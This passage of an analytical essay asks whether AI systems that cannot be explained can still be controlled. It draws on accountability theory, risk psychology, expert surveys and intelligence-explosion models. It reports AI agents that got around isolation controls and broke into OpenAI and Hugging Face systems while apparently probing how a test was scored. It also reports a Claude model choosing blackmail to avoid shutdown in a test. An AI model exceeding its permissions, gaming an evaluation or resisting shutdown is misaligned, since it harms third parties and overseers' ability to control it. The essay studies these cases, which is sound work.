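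The other way is to measure a system's inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll's example is an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely people who have been arrested are to be arrested again. COMPAS wrongly rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Kroll says that this disparity follows mathematically from a difference in arrest rates and the requirement that a given score mean the same level of risk for everyone. So people could discover and explain the disparity without examining the program's inner workings.

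Kroll's argument is harder to apply to models that developers train rather than specify. Developers can choose what to reward in training, but many different mechanisms can earn the same reward, and they may behave differently in new situations. It is also impossible to turn "be helpful and harmless" into a complete list of requirements. Kroll writes that the behaviours of any human artefact "are considered during its design and construction". This is too strong for a general-purpose model, because its developers often discover what it can do only after training it.

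Kroll anticipates part of this objection. He says that inscrutability is a choice, perhaps a lazy one, when people build systems by applying learning methods to data without thinking about the purpose. That is a fair criticism of a careless lender, but careful developers of language models face the same difficulty. He also concedes that nobody has settled how to do white-box testing of learned systems, which is testing that uses their internals.

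Kroll's view is more convincing about responsibility than about control. A company that cannot explain its model can still explain why it gave the model access to the internet, and people can hold it to account for that decision. But people can hold a company to account for an accident without having been able to prevent it. His approach helps prevent accidents mainly through the parts of the system that people specify, such as the model's permissions, the tools it can use and the records it leaves.

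Responsibility can require explanations. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* that if an AI system refuses someone a loan, a welfare benefit or parole, and nobody can explain the decision, that person has no meaningful way to appeal. Kroll doubts that a right to individual explanations would solve such problems, and would rather make institutions show that their systems are fit for purpose. That would protect applicants as a group, but it would do less for an applicant who thinks the system is right about most people and wrong about her. Both writers still want oversight of how institutions choose and check their systems, as well as of the results.

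### Answers built from readable steps

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts something close to the premise that AI's opacity is permanent. According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, he said in an October 2024 talk that, for fundamental reasons, he did not expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, although researchers could find interesting clues. He still hoped that the process by which an AI reaches its answers could be divided into interpretable parts.

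In another talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he describes a way to do this with what he calls a Scientist AI. It would learn to express latent variables, meaning causes and other facts that nobody observes directly, as statements in ordinary language. Its training would aim at the probability of a statement Y, given some context X and all the available data D:

P(Y | X, D)

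Take a simplified example with a borrower. Suppose the system states that there is a 10% chance that she will lose her job, that she would then have a 40% chance of failing to repay, and that she otherwise has a 5% chance. The overall probability is

0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.085

A loan officer can follow this calculation and compare each number with past records. If the 10% looks wrong for someone with her job, the officer can correct it and see how the answer changes.

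A neural network would still supply the numbers, so nobody could fully explain where the 10% came from. The network's internal representation of "lose her job" might also differ slightly from what a reader would understand by the phrase. The proposal therefore confines the opacity to smaller steps instead of removing it. This could still be a large improvement over the written reasoning of today's models, which often omits the real cause of an answer. If the system computes its answer from the stated steps, they cannot be an explanation made up afterwards. Developers would have to ensure that the system cannot reach its answer any other way, and it would need to perform about as well as ordinary models for companies to want it.

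Bengio's position shows that the permanence premise does not establish the argument's conclusion by itself, since someone can believe that nobody will ever interpret neural networks and still try to build controllable systems out of them.

### What failed in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran internal tests of its models' cybersecurity skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In an August report, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

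Several things went wrong. Before taking this as proof that people cannot control a system they cannot explain, we should ask whether they could have prevented each problem without being able to explain the models.

| What went wrong | Type of failure | Could people have prevented it without explaining the models? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in a test that was meant to be isolated reached outside systems | Configuration and permissions | Probably, with stronger isolation |
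| The models ran with reduced safeguards | Configuration | Yes |
| OpenAI missed or did not act on earlier warning signs | Monitoring and response | Yes |
| The models pursued their task by unauthorised means | Training | Possibly, but an explanation would have helped |

The clearest case is the Hugging Face breach, where anyone who had taken the warning signs seriously could have predicted more trouble from the models' record alone. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour behind the attack emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

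Better monitoring might have caught the attack itself. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that guardrails the company already uses in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own guardrails, and detecting an attack does not guarantee that anyone stops it in time. The earlier months also received little outside scrutiny. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to analyse only the events of 7–13 July.

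Isolation is harder than the table may suggest. No engineer can find every flaw in a complicated computer system, and these models were good at finding flaws. Hundreds of agents were looking, so the defenders faced the problem that Ashby's law describes. They could still have reduced the number of ways out, for example by keeping the test on separate machines.

It is harder to say why the models acted as they did. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to help them pass the test, and that OpenAI had found no malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who helped write its report said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do. In August METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. These accounts only partly overlap, and even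 a correct account of the agents' aims would not explain why training had produced models that pursued those aims by attacking another company.

OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as much as a failure of security. This seems right, since security failures gave the models the opportunity, but something in their training made them take it. Developers can sometimes train a tendency away without tracing its cause, so explaining this one may not have been the only way to prevent the attack. Most of OpenAI's plan of action doesn't require explaining the models either. It combines stronger infrastructure security, monitoring of models' written reasoning, work on alignment, and a more centralised response to incidents.

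### A release that tests stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI could detect this failure and withhold the model from the public without knowing which neurons were responsible.

The decision worked because the tests revealed a problem. If a model fails a realistic test of whether it respects its limits, the company has a good reason to hold it back, whatever the cause of the failure. A pass is a weaker reason to release it, because the model may have recognised the test or the tests may have missed the situations that matter.

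Withholding a release also leaves the model running inside the company. OpenAI says the July attack was driven mainly by a research model that it used only internally, so not releasing that model would not have prevented the attack. Behavioural tests have to influence what a company lets a model do during development, as well as whether customers can use it.

### What explanation adds

Suppose someone leaves a window in the heated room slightly open, so that each kilowatt now keeps the room only 2.5 degrees warmer than outdoors instead of 5. It is still 0 °C outside, and the controller raises the heater's power from 4 to 8 kilowatts. The thermometer still reads 20 °C, so anyone who looks only at the temperature will think nothing has changed.

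Then the outdoor temperature falls to −10 °C. Keeping the room at 20 °C would take 12 kilowatts, but the heater can supply only 10, and the room cools to 15 °C. The feedback had hidden the fault until it could no longer compensate for it. Someone who had investigated why the power had doubled would have found the window and closed it, which is a better repair than buying a larger heater. They could also have worked out in advance the coldest weather that the heating could cope with:

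with the window open: 20 − 10 × 2.5 = −5 °C

with the window closed: 20 − 10 × 5 = −30 °C

They would not have to wait for a night at −30 °C to find out.

Explanations of AI systems could help in similar ways. Geiger (2024), in *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, treats predicting, controlling and understanding models as three separate things that interpretability might make possible. People can already predict and control models to some extent without interpretability, but finding the cause of a fault is much harder. OpenAI's alignment plan after the July attack covers both main stages of training, as well as evaluation and auditing, which is sensible when nobody knows exactly where a problem came from. If researchers could trace the behaviour to a particular kind of training task, the company could change that task and check whether the behaviour disappeared.

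Knowing the cause of a bad behaviour also makes it easier to repair a model without damaging it. Further training on good examples may reduce the behaviour only in situations like those examples, or make the model too cautious elsewhere. A developer who knew which mechanism produced the behaviour could change that mechanism and leave the rest of the model mostly alone. They would still need to test the result, because the same mechanism might also contribute to useful behaviour.

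Explanation could add most where testing is impossible or too dangerous. A tester can build a fake power station and see whether an agent attacks it, but the agent may realise it is fake, and nobody can responsibly give the agent control of a real one to see what it does. For reactor vessels, fracture theory gave engineers an assurance that successful tests could not. No explanation of an AI agent can yet give that kind of assurance.

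## How fear and fiction affect expert judgements

When neither tests nor explanations give enough assurance, people have to rely on judgement, often that of experts. Some experts expect AI systems to improve suddenly and escape human control. Critics say these forecasts are based more on fear of mysterious machines, and on films about them, than on evidence. If the critics are right, the argument from opacity may persuade people for reasons that have little to do with its premises.

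### Dread and the unknown

In 1987 the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised about a decade of research in *Perception of Risk*. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on scales such as how new and how controllable each one was. Most of the ratings reduced to two factors. Hazards high on "dread" seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, while those high on "unknown" are new, hard to observe and poorly understood by science. How risky the public thought a hazard was depended mainly on dread.

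In one study, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings mostly followed estimates of yearly deaths. But the study included only fifteen experts, and Gene Rowe and George Wright, who reviewed nine studies of this kind in 2001, found little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately than the public. An AI researcher who estimates the chance of human extinction also has no yearly death figures to follow, because such a disaster has never happened.

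The argument from opacity starts with a claim that fits Slovic's "unknown" factor, that nobody can explain the system, and ends with one that fits his "dread" factor, that nobody can control it. Slovic kept the factors separate because many hazards are high on only one. For example, people rated microwave ovens as unknown but not dreadful. Someone who feels that an unexplained machine must be uncontrollable may be confusing the two factors, and still has to defend premises 3 and 4.

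People also judge things by whether they have a generally good or bad feeling about them, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic. In 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues gave participants a short text about a technology such as nuclear power. Participants who read that its benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of its risks, although the text did not mention risks. Slovic and colleagues found a similar effect in experts when they asked British toxicologists to rate thirty chemicals from good to bad, then to judge the risk from an exposure less than a hundredth of the level that would concern a regulator. The risks should all have been about equally low, but 95 of the 97 toxicologists judged the chemicals they liked less to be riskier.

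The availability heuristic is a different shortcut, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1973. In one of their experiments, people heard a list of 39 names in which one sex had slightly fewer names but more famous ones. Of the 99 participants, 80 thought the list had more names of that sex. Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine one candidate winning, and they then thought that candidate more likely to win.

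### Stories as evidence

Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk, noticed that people who heard about advanced AI often brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. In a 2007 essay he called this generalization from fictional evidence. Screenwriters invent film scenes, so unlike historical cases, those scenes are not evidence of what machines do. People rarely believe that a film is true, but they may still start from it when they judge real AI, and adjust too little. Yudkowsky is among the most alarmed writers on AI, and he objected to using films that support his own side as much as those that don't.

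A story also adds detail, which makes an event less probable but often makes it seem more probable. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it requires the same break plus an invasion. Yet the typical estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and break together and 0.14% for the break alone.

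Fiction can also make a danger seem less likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that hardly any film ends with humanity suddenly going extinct, because that would make a dull story. Filmgoers may therefore overestimate the chance of a war with robots and underestimate the chance of a disaster without a war or heroes.

Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, described a related problem in MIT Technology Review in 2017. He imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who sees it play films, light up a dark room and do arithmetic. Newton might guess that it could also turn lead into gold, and he probably wouldn't guess that it needs recharging. A device seems like magic to someone who has no idea how it works, and magic has no obvious limits. Brooks says he meets this problem in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), where people tell him he doesn't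 understand how powerful it will be. Nobody can refute this claim, but Brooks replies that everything in the universe has limits.

Brooks is right that not knowing a limit is no reason to think there isn't one, but we can also be ignorant of what a system could do. In the same article he wrote that programs that could label a photo of people playing Frisbee had "no chance" of saying whether a person can eat a Frisbee. That was true of the programs he was describing, but chatbots now answer such questions easily. He also called the success of deep learning an isolated event, a claim that has held up badly.

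An opaque AI system can trigger all of these effects at once. It feels unknown because nobody can see what it is doing or fully explain why. A few companies control it, so most people feel that they have no control over it, which adds dread. They can't picture how it works, so they picture the nearest example, and for a thinking machine that probably comes from a film, which also supplies a motive and an ending. Since nobody can state the system's limits, nothing they imagine seems impossible. Steamboat passengers didn't know why boilers burst either, but they knew roughly the worst that a boiler could do. This is only a hypothesis based on separate findings, but it would explain why the step from "unexplained" to "uncontrollable" feels so natural.

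### What is known about the public

In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined about 300 works and found four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope AI will bring long life, ease, gratification and power over others, but fear it will take away their humanity, make them obsolete, estrange them from each other and rise up against them. With Kate Coughlan, they also surveyed 1,078 British adults about these hopes and fears. Only the hope for an easier life produced more excitement than concern.

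That survey shows that people share the fears found in fiction, but not that fiction caused them, because writers also draw on fears their readers already have. Experiments can test whether fiction causes fear, and the results so far are modest. In 2018 Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Reminding people of such films before questioning them had no general effect on their opinions, though it seemed to strengthen the link among frequent viewers. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Headlines about AI destroying humanity made readers more worried about that, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

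Fear of losing control of AI was widespread before the attack on Hugging Face. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 63% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, suggests that the incidents of summer 2026 brought such fears into public consciousness, but a majority already held them. The incidents may have made the fears more vivid. In the same YouGov poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, so many people probably see AI as both useful and dangerous. If feelings alone determined their judgements, we would expect them to see it as one or the other.

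There is much less evidence about AI experts. It comes mainly from surveys that were not designed to measure fear, and there seems to be no published experiment in which AI researchers read a frightening story and then made a forecast. The toxicologists and the analysts in Istanbul were not immune to these effects despite their expertise, but neither group was judging AI.

### The same question, half a century apart

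AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. Its fourth edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, although the answers date from December 2024. Some respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others estimate when machines will be able to take over every occupation on the same terms. A job consists of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. In every edition it has been later by decades:

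| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that every occupation can be automated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the new edition, reports that the survey team does not know why the gap is so large. The team had called the two ideas "conceptually similar" in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. One possible reason for the gap is that the questions about occupations begin with particular jobs, such as surgeon, and ask for a job that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents then reach the main question with a hard case in mind. This would be an example of the availability heuristic, but one that pushes the predicted dates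 later.

Fear can't easily explain the gap, since neither question mentions danger. But if rewording the question can shift the answer by 56 years, the dates deserve little confidence, whether alarming or reassuring.

The questions about catastrophe show a smaller effect. In the 2023 edition, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 10% among respondents who were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. This is the mistake from Istanbul again, because a catastrophe with a particular cause can't be more likely than one with any cause. The second group may have been reacting to the thought of losing control, which is central to Slovic's dread. AI Impacts' *FAQ* stresses that four differently worded questions all gave similar medians, 5%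 or in one case 10%. Both points are fair, since the medians are roughly similar but the narrower question shouldn't have the higher one.

The difference may not have lasted. In the 2024 answers, the mean was 18.3% for the general question and 18.2% for all three versions together, so the other two can't have been much higher on average. The median for the general question had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen by only about two percentage points. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few of them change their minds.

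It is also unclear whom these figures represent. Portfolio reports that only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. It also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The two results are compatible, because a person can think there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and still worry more about deepfakes, which 83% of the AI Impacts respondents considered a substantial or extreme concern.

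The surveys contain some evidence that general feelings about AI don't determine the answers. In AI Impacts' *2023 ai survey of 2778 six things*, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. People who simply like or dislike a technology don't answer this way. Still, the optimists may have given lower risk estimates than the pessimists, as the affect heuristic would predict.

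The 2023 survey included a question about whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. According to HackerNoon's *2000 researchers predict the future of ai*, only 20% of respondents thought this likely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the same researchers' combined forecasts gave at least a 50% chance that an AI system could download and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. So most of them expected abilities to arrive before explanations. This supports premise 1 for the next few years, but not the permanence premise, because the question covered only what users would know in 2028, not what researchers might eventually explain.

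### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas like this. This counts against the claim that alarm comes from ignorance, but it doesn't show that learning the ideas causes concern, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about them.

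For its 2024 report on why people disagree about AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, most of whom were forecasters with excellent records. After weeks of reading and debate, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave about a 40% chance of some very bad outcome connected with AI in that time, and the sceptics about 30%.

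The sceptics mostly doubted that things would go wrong soon, and thought such a radical change needed strong evidence. They were not confident that people would always control AI. The concerned participants thought that a machine more capable than people was dangerous unless someone showed otherwise. Neither starting point is obviously a product of fear. But the long debate changed participants' views so little that much of their disagreement must come from general views about how the world changes, which are hard to test.

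The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of experts, whose forecasts vary widely. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of these experts gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. In the institute's 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, participants estimated when AI would manage software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for the forecasters with the best records, and 2037 for the public. The public's date is later than we would expect from people who are easily carried away by talk of AI.

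Even the panel's reporting had a framing problem. Its organisers first announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. The discussion of *introducing leap the longitudinal expert ai panel* explains that the experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had matched the rapid scenario. Someone certain that progress would be moderate might still answer 23% if they expected about a quarter of their colleagues to call it rapid. After a critic objected, the institute corrected the wording.

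### A forecast of sudden progress

The forecast closest to the fears in films is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that machines that build better machines are a familiar science-fiction threat, but that researchers take the mechanism seriously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) concludes that one is possible, and calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. The 22 researchers who wrote it include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

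Their model is simple. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how much harder improvements are to find as the software gets better. If AI systems do all the research, better software means proportionally more research labour, so E grows in step with A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

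A^(λ−β)

and progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If λ were 0.9 and β were 1, each doubling would instead take about 7% longer than the last, and nine would take about 54 months, compared with about 40 months if today's pace continued.

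The evidence can't yet rule out either case. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, and one of them runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so they may be too high if some of the progress attributed to software came from hardware. But most of them leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which could make them too low. Even if r is high, progress could be limited because experiments need computing power, some research tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more regardless of the number of automated researchers.

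Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that the most extreme runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that much depends on how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes making AI researchers cheaper to run from enabling them to do new kinds of task. If they only become cheaper, progress is eventually held up by the tasks that only people can do. It is also unclear whether the figures AI companies publish about faster research are the ones that matter most.

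Chan and colleagues identify a number their conclusion depends on, admit that it might be too low, and list the company data that would help to estimate it. Their argument does not rely on a film or on the idea that an opaque machine has no limits. Readers can dispute the forecast without guessing how the researchers felt when they wrote it.

Their argument about control is less quantitative. They expect that as AI takes over more of the research, people will have fewer chances to notice problems and will eventually lose the expertise to fix them. This is plausible, but it would make control harder, not impossible. It also affects how to read the historical examples of technologies that people used before understanding them, because those people had decades to learn and researchers in an intelligence explosion might have months.

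### Does it matter where a belief came from?

In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) argues that AI companies encourage a frightening story about AI. His main example is a test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 the role of an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails saying that an engineer planned to shut it down, and others implying that he was having an affair. The set-up left it with little choice but to blackmail him or accept the shutdown, and it chose blackmail 84% of the time. Reports of the test mentioned that AI systems are black boxes, as though the opacity hid malicious motives. Salvaggio says the opacity concerns statistics, not ethics, and that the model was continuing the story it had been given.

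He also sees a business incentive. People would normally think a product was bad if its maker couldn't control it, but when they are in awe of it, they see the same defect as a sign of power. He points out that companies could reveal much of what outsiders don't know, such as their training data and the hidden instructions they give to models. Like Cofone's insurer, they find it convenient when people mistake information that is kept secret for something nobody can explain.

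These are good criticisms of how people report such tests. A scenario that allows only two choices can't show how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. But it can show that a model will do so under some conditions, which is worth knowing if a user might create those conditions. Salvaggio also goes too far when he says that whatever appears most often in the data appears most often in the output. The addition network in the second section correctly answered sums that weren't in its training data. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke into a real company without a script that limited their choices to blackmail or death. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also didn't support his worry that talk of doom draws concern away from present harms.

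Even if he is right about why people fear AI, that would not show that the fear is mistaken. The philosopher Guy Kahane set out the general form of such debunking arguments in 2011. A debunker argues that people are not justified in holding a belief because the process that explains why they hold it would have produced it whether or not it was true. To show that the belief is false, the debunker needs other evidence.

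Bayes' rule makes the point more exact. If the fact that experts are alarmed is our only new evidence, then

new odds of danger = old odds × P(alarm if there is danger) / P(alarm if there is none)

Showing that experts' alarm comes from fear and fiction removes a reason to raise an estimate of the danger, but gives no reason to lower the estimate below where it started. Suppose someone starts with a 10% chance of serious danger (odds of 1 to 9). If 60% of experts would be alarmed by a real danger and only 10% without one, learning that a typical expert is alarmed multiplies the odds by 6, and the chance rises to 40%. If fear and films would alarm 50% of experts even without a real danger, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.2, and the chance is about 12%. If the alarm had nothing to do with the facts, the chance would stay at 10%.

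The rule also treats experts like instruments whose readings we have to interpret. It is more useful for experts to give their reasons, because other people can check those reasons. For example, an equation about research labour is no less sound if its author was once afraid of robots.

A true belief can start in fiction. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells that described atomic bombs. The following year Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction and tried to keep his patent on it secret. He later said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells. Many other novels have been wrong, and neither Wells's novel nor Rutherford's authority was good evidence about whether a bomb would work. Experiments with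 uranium in 1939 settled whether a chain reaction was possible.

### Errors in the other direction

Anyone who uses psychology to discount alarm has to apply it to reassurance as well. A scenario can seem silly just because it resembles a film, and dismissing it for that reason is generalization from fictional evidence too. An expert may also keep quiet about a concern to avoid looking like a crank.

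Commercial interest can lead people to exaggerate the dangers of AI or to play them down. Salvaggio thinks that fear helps to sell AI. But Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claims that executives tone down their fears for the press and express them in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Outsiders can't easily check his claim. In 1992 Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Slovic found that toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did, which suggests that employers influence experts or attract those who already agree.

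The experts who speak out about AI risk are not a random sample. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews in which Neel Nanda put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and another researcher put it at about half. The organisers admit that they found interviewees through their own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the interviewees, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

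Forecasts of AI's abilities have recently been too low more often than too high. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Its best forecasters said 2.3% and its domain experts 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a range of forecasts with the following year and a half of progress. He found that forecasters with excellent records and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Mostly only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's own forecasts were also too low.

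This record is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast just because it sounds extreme. It is weaker support for forecasts of catastrophe, because someone who correctly predicts how soon AI will do advanced mathematics may still be wrong about whether people will be able to control it.

### Telling fear from evidence

To test whether fear biases expert judgements, researchers could give two random groups of AI experts the same facts and show one group a frightening film scene first. The scene should make no difference to their estimates, so if that group gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, the scene would have caused the increase. Asking experts whether they are afraid would not settle the matter, since a person who had found good evidence of a catastrophe would be afraid too. The 2023 survey, with its higher figure for a catastrophe caused by loss of control, is the nearest thing to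 such an experiment so far. Researchers could also test for the opposite bias by telling one group that a scenario came from a novel and the other that it came from a technical report.

Another test compares different forecasts by the same person. Fear should raise the probabilities an expert assigns to dreadful events but not to harmless ones. If an alarmed expert also expects early progress in translation or mathematics, they probably believe that AI is advancing quickly, and their record on the harmless questions shows whether they are right. If their forecasts are accurate on those questions but far too high for accidents and attacks, fear becomes a better explanation.

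It also helps when people say in advance what would change their minds. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". His answer is honest, but it gives nobody a way to find out whether the figure should be 1% or 30%. In the same week, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, now saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control very soon. His warning is more informative than the same warning from someone who has always given it, though how much more depends on what changed his mind.

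The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, makes this easier to judge. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that reads much like a novel and so invites the mistake from Istanbul. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the group found in February 2026 that progress had reached about two-thirds of the pace it had expected, and it moved its forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) shifted the group's forecasts earlier. The group now thinks that AI researchers better than any human will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

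Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI. The change depends heavily on that uncertain estimate, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. But in February the forecasters moved their dates later, which they would have had little reason to do if they were simply afraid. If better measurements put the speed-up near 1.3, they should move the dates later again, and anyone can check whether they do.
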